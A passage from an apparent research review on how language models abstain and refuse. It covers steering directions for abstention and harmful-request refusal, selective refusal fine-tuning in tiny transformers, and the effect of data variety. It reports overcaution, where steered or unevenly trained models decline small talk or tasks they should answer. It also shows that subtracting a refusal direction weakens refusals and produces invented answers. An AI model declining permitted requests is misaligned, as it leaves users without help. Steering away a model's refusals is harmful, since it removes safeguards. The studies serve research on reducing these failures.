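Here $\mathbf{x}(q)$ is the activity at the last token of prompt $q$, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the resulting direction. Researchers steer a model by adding a positive or negative multiple of $\mathbf{r}$ to its activity as it generates text.

Lim and colleagues found separate directions for three reasons to abstain: a passage that lacks the answer, an unsolvable mathematics problem and a false premise. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. A single combined direction accounted for 55% to 67% of the three, compared with 33% if they had been unrelated. Adding this combined direction made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered, even though the researchers had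 not used trivia to find it. The different kinds of abstention therefore seem to share something.

The combined direction may represent a general tendency to withhold a reply rather than a recognition that something is wrong with the question. When the researchers applied it to conversational openers, which give no reason to abstain, the share that the models declined rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama 3.1 normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" in kind, but with steering it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context.

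The abstention direction had a similarity of 0.25 to 0.68 with the direction for refusing harmful requests, and the two produced different wording. When Lim and colleagues asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, steering it towards abstention made it say that there was no record of such a person. Steering it towards refusal made it say that it couldn't provide the information. But subtracting the abstention direction also weakened refusals of harmful requests, so the two behaviours aren't independent.

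Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used more closely matched prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in the phrase that gives a reason to decline. For example, asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous unless the question specifies the 2006 film. For ignorance, they replaced real names with invented ones, and for harm, they replaced a harmful task with an ordinary one, such as planning meals.

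In Qwen3 4B, the most effective directions had similarities of 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, 0.19 between ignorance and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These are low, but two random directions would typically have a similarity within 0.02 of zero. Steering with the ambiguity direction changed how often the model admitted ignorance but not how often it refused harmful requests. Steering with either the ignorance or the harm direction affected both of the other behaviours. In one case, the model had responded that it didn't recall a film character, but after Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, it named an invented actress as having played her.

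In both studies, refusal and abstention overlap without being the same, but the overlaps are larger in Lim and colleagues' study. This may be partly because the studies used different models. Lim and colleagues also took their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, so their refusal direction may include differences in topic.

A reasonable interpretation is that models have a partly shared tendency to decline and more specific ways of recognising when to do so. Demonstrations that strengthened only the shared tendency would make a model decline prompts it should answer, much as steering made models decline small talk. The two studies show that the behaviours can affect each other, but neither trained a model on demonstrations, so they don't show that SFT on one would improve the other.

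### Refusing one task and keeping a similar one

A developer also needs to prevent declining from spreading to similar prompts that deserve answers. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* that preventing this spread can depend on the mix of tasks in pretraining. They used very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with two layers.

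The networks were trained to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Each prompt gives four worked examples and then a new string. After examples such as "kqzbn:k" and "fhdsi:f", the right continuation of "jaegm:" is "j". Some networks saw the two tasks equally often throughout pretraining. Others began with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mix. All 100 networks with the uneven start learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with an even mix throughout did.

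The researchers then took the networks that had learned both tasks and trained them to refuse one. The fine-tuning examples were 90% refusals and 10% correct answers to the task the networks should keep. Networks with uneven pretraining learned to refuse the right task and rarely refused the other. Networks with even pretraining refused both at first, then recovered on the task they were supposed to keep.

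To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention, which moves information between positions in the text. In networks with uneven pretraining, this cut accuracy on copy-first to 2% and left copy-last at 99%. In the other networks, it cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. Those networks used the same part for both tasks, so training them to refuse one changed how they did the other. A constant mix of 85% and 15% also reduced the needless refusals, so the mix didn't have to change gradually.

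A second experiment was closer to good-only data. Larger but still tiny networks learned to write short profiles of people, under rules such as that anyone called Alice must be a builder. On average, 40% of the pretraining examples broke a rule. After the researchers fine-tuned them on correct profiles alone, the networks almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. But when a prompt made a particular rule apply, networks that had seen a constant share of violations during pretraining broke it more often than networks that had seen few at first and more later. A developer who checked only what the networks wrote freely would have missed this difference.

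Nobody knows whether these effects occur in large models, which learn thousands of overlapping tasks from unsorted text. If they do, two models could respond differently to the same refusal examples because of their pretraining. The recovery in the first experiment is another reason to include answered look-alikes, since those networks' training still included correct answers to the task they were wrongly refusing.

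### Variety or number

For topic restriction, Yunis and colleagues found that most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. But after SFT on 2,048 declined prompts about mathematics and programs, the model declined only 28% of new kinds of request. A developer collecting 2,000 demonstrations would probably do better to spread them over many kinds of prompt than to take them all from one or two.

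In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, the number of different reasons for declining mattered much more than the difficulty of the examples or the wording of the refusals. When they replaced their chosen wrong images with random ones, the rate of unsupported answers went from 6.1% to 5.8%. Using one refusal sentence for every bad image, instead of one for black images and another for wrong ones, gave 5.5%. Leaving out a whole domain also made little difference, but leaving out the black images brought back unsupported answers on them.

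The answered examples need variety too. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, studied models that receive retrieved passages with each question. When all the passages were irrelevant, the models often declined questions they could have answered from memory. R-Tuning made these refusals more common. Training with both helpful and irrelevant passages reduced them. The target was an answer if either the model or the passages could supply it, and a refusal otherwise. An irrelevant passage therefore sometimes comes with an answer and sometimes with a refusal, so the model can't use the passage alone to decide.

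The number of examples a model needs for each reason to abstain depends on whether it can already recognise that reason. One payphone question was enough for Qwen3 models because they often noticed missing information before the training. But 1,000 associated errors taught Llama 3 to abstain on only a third of new ones. More such examples may not help much, because the model's internal activity differs little between those errors and facts.
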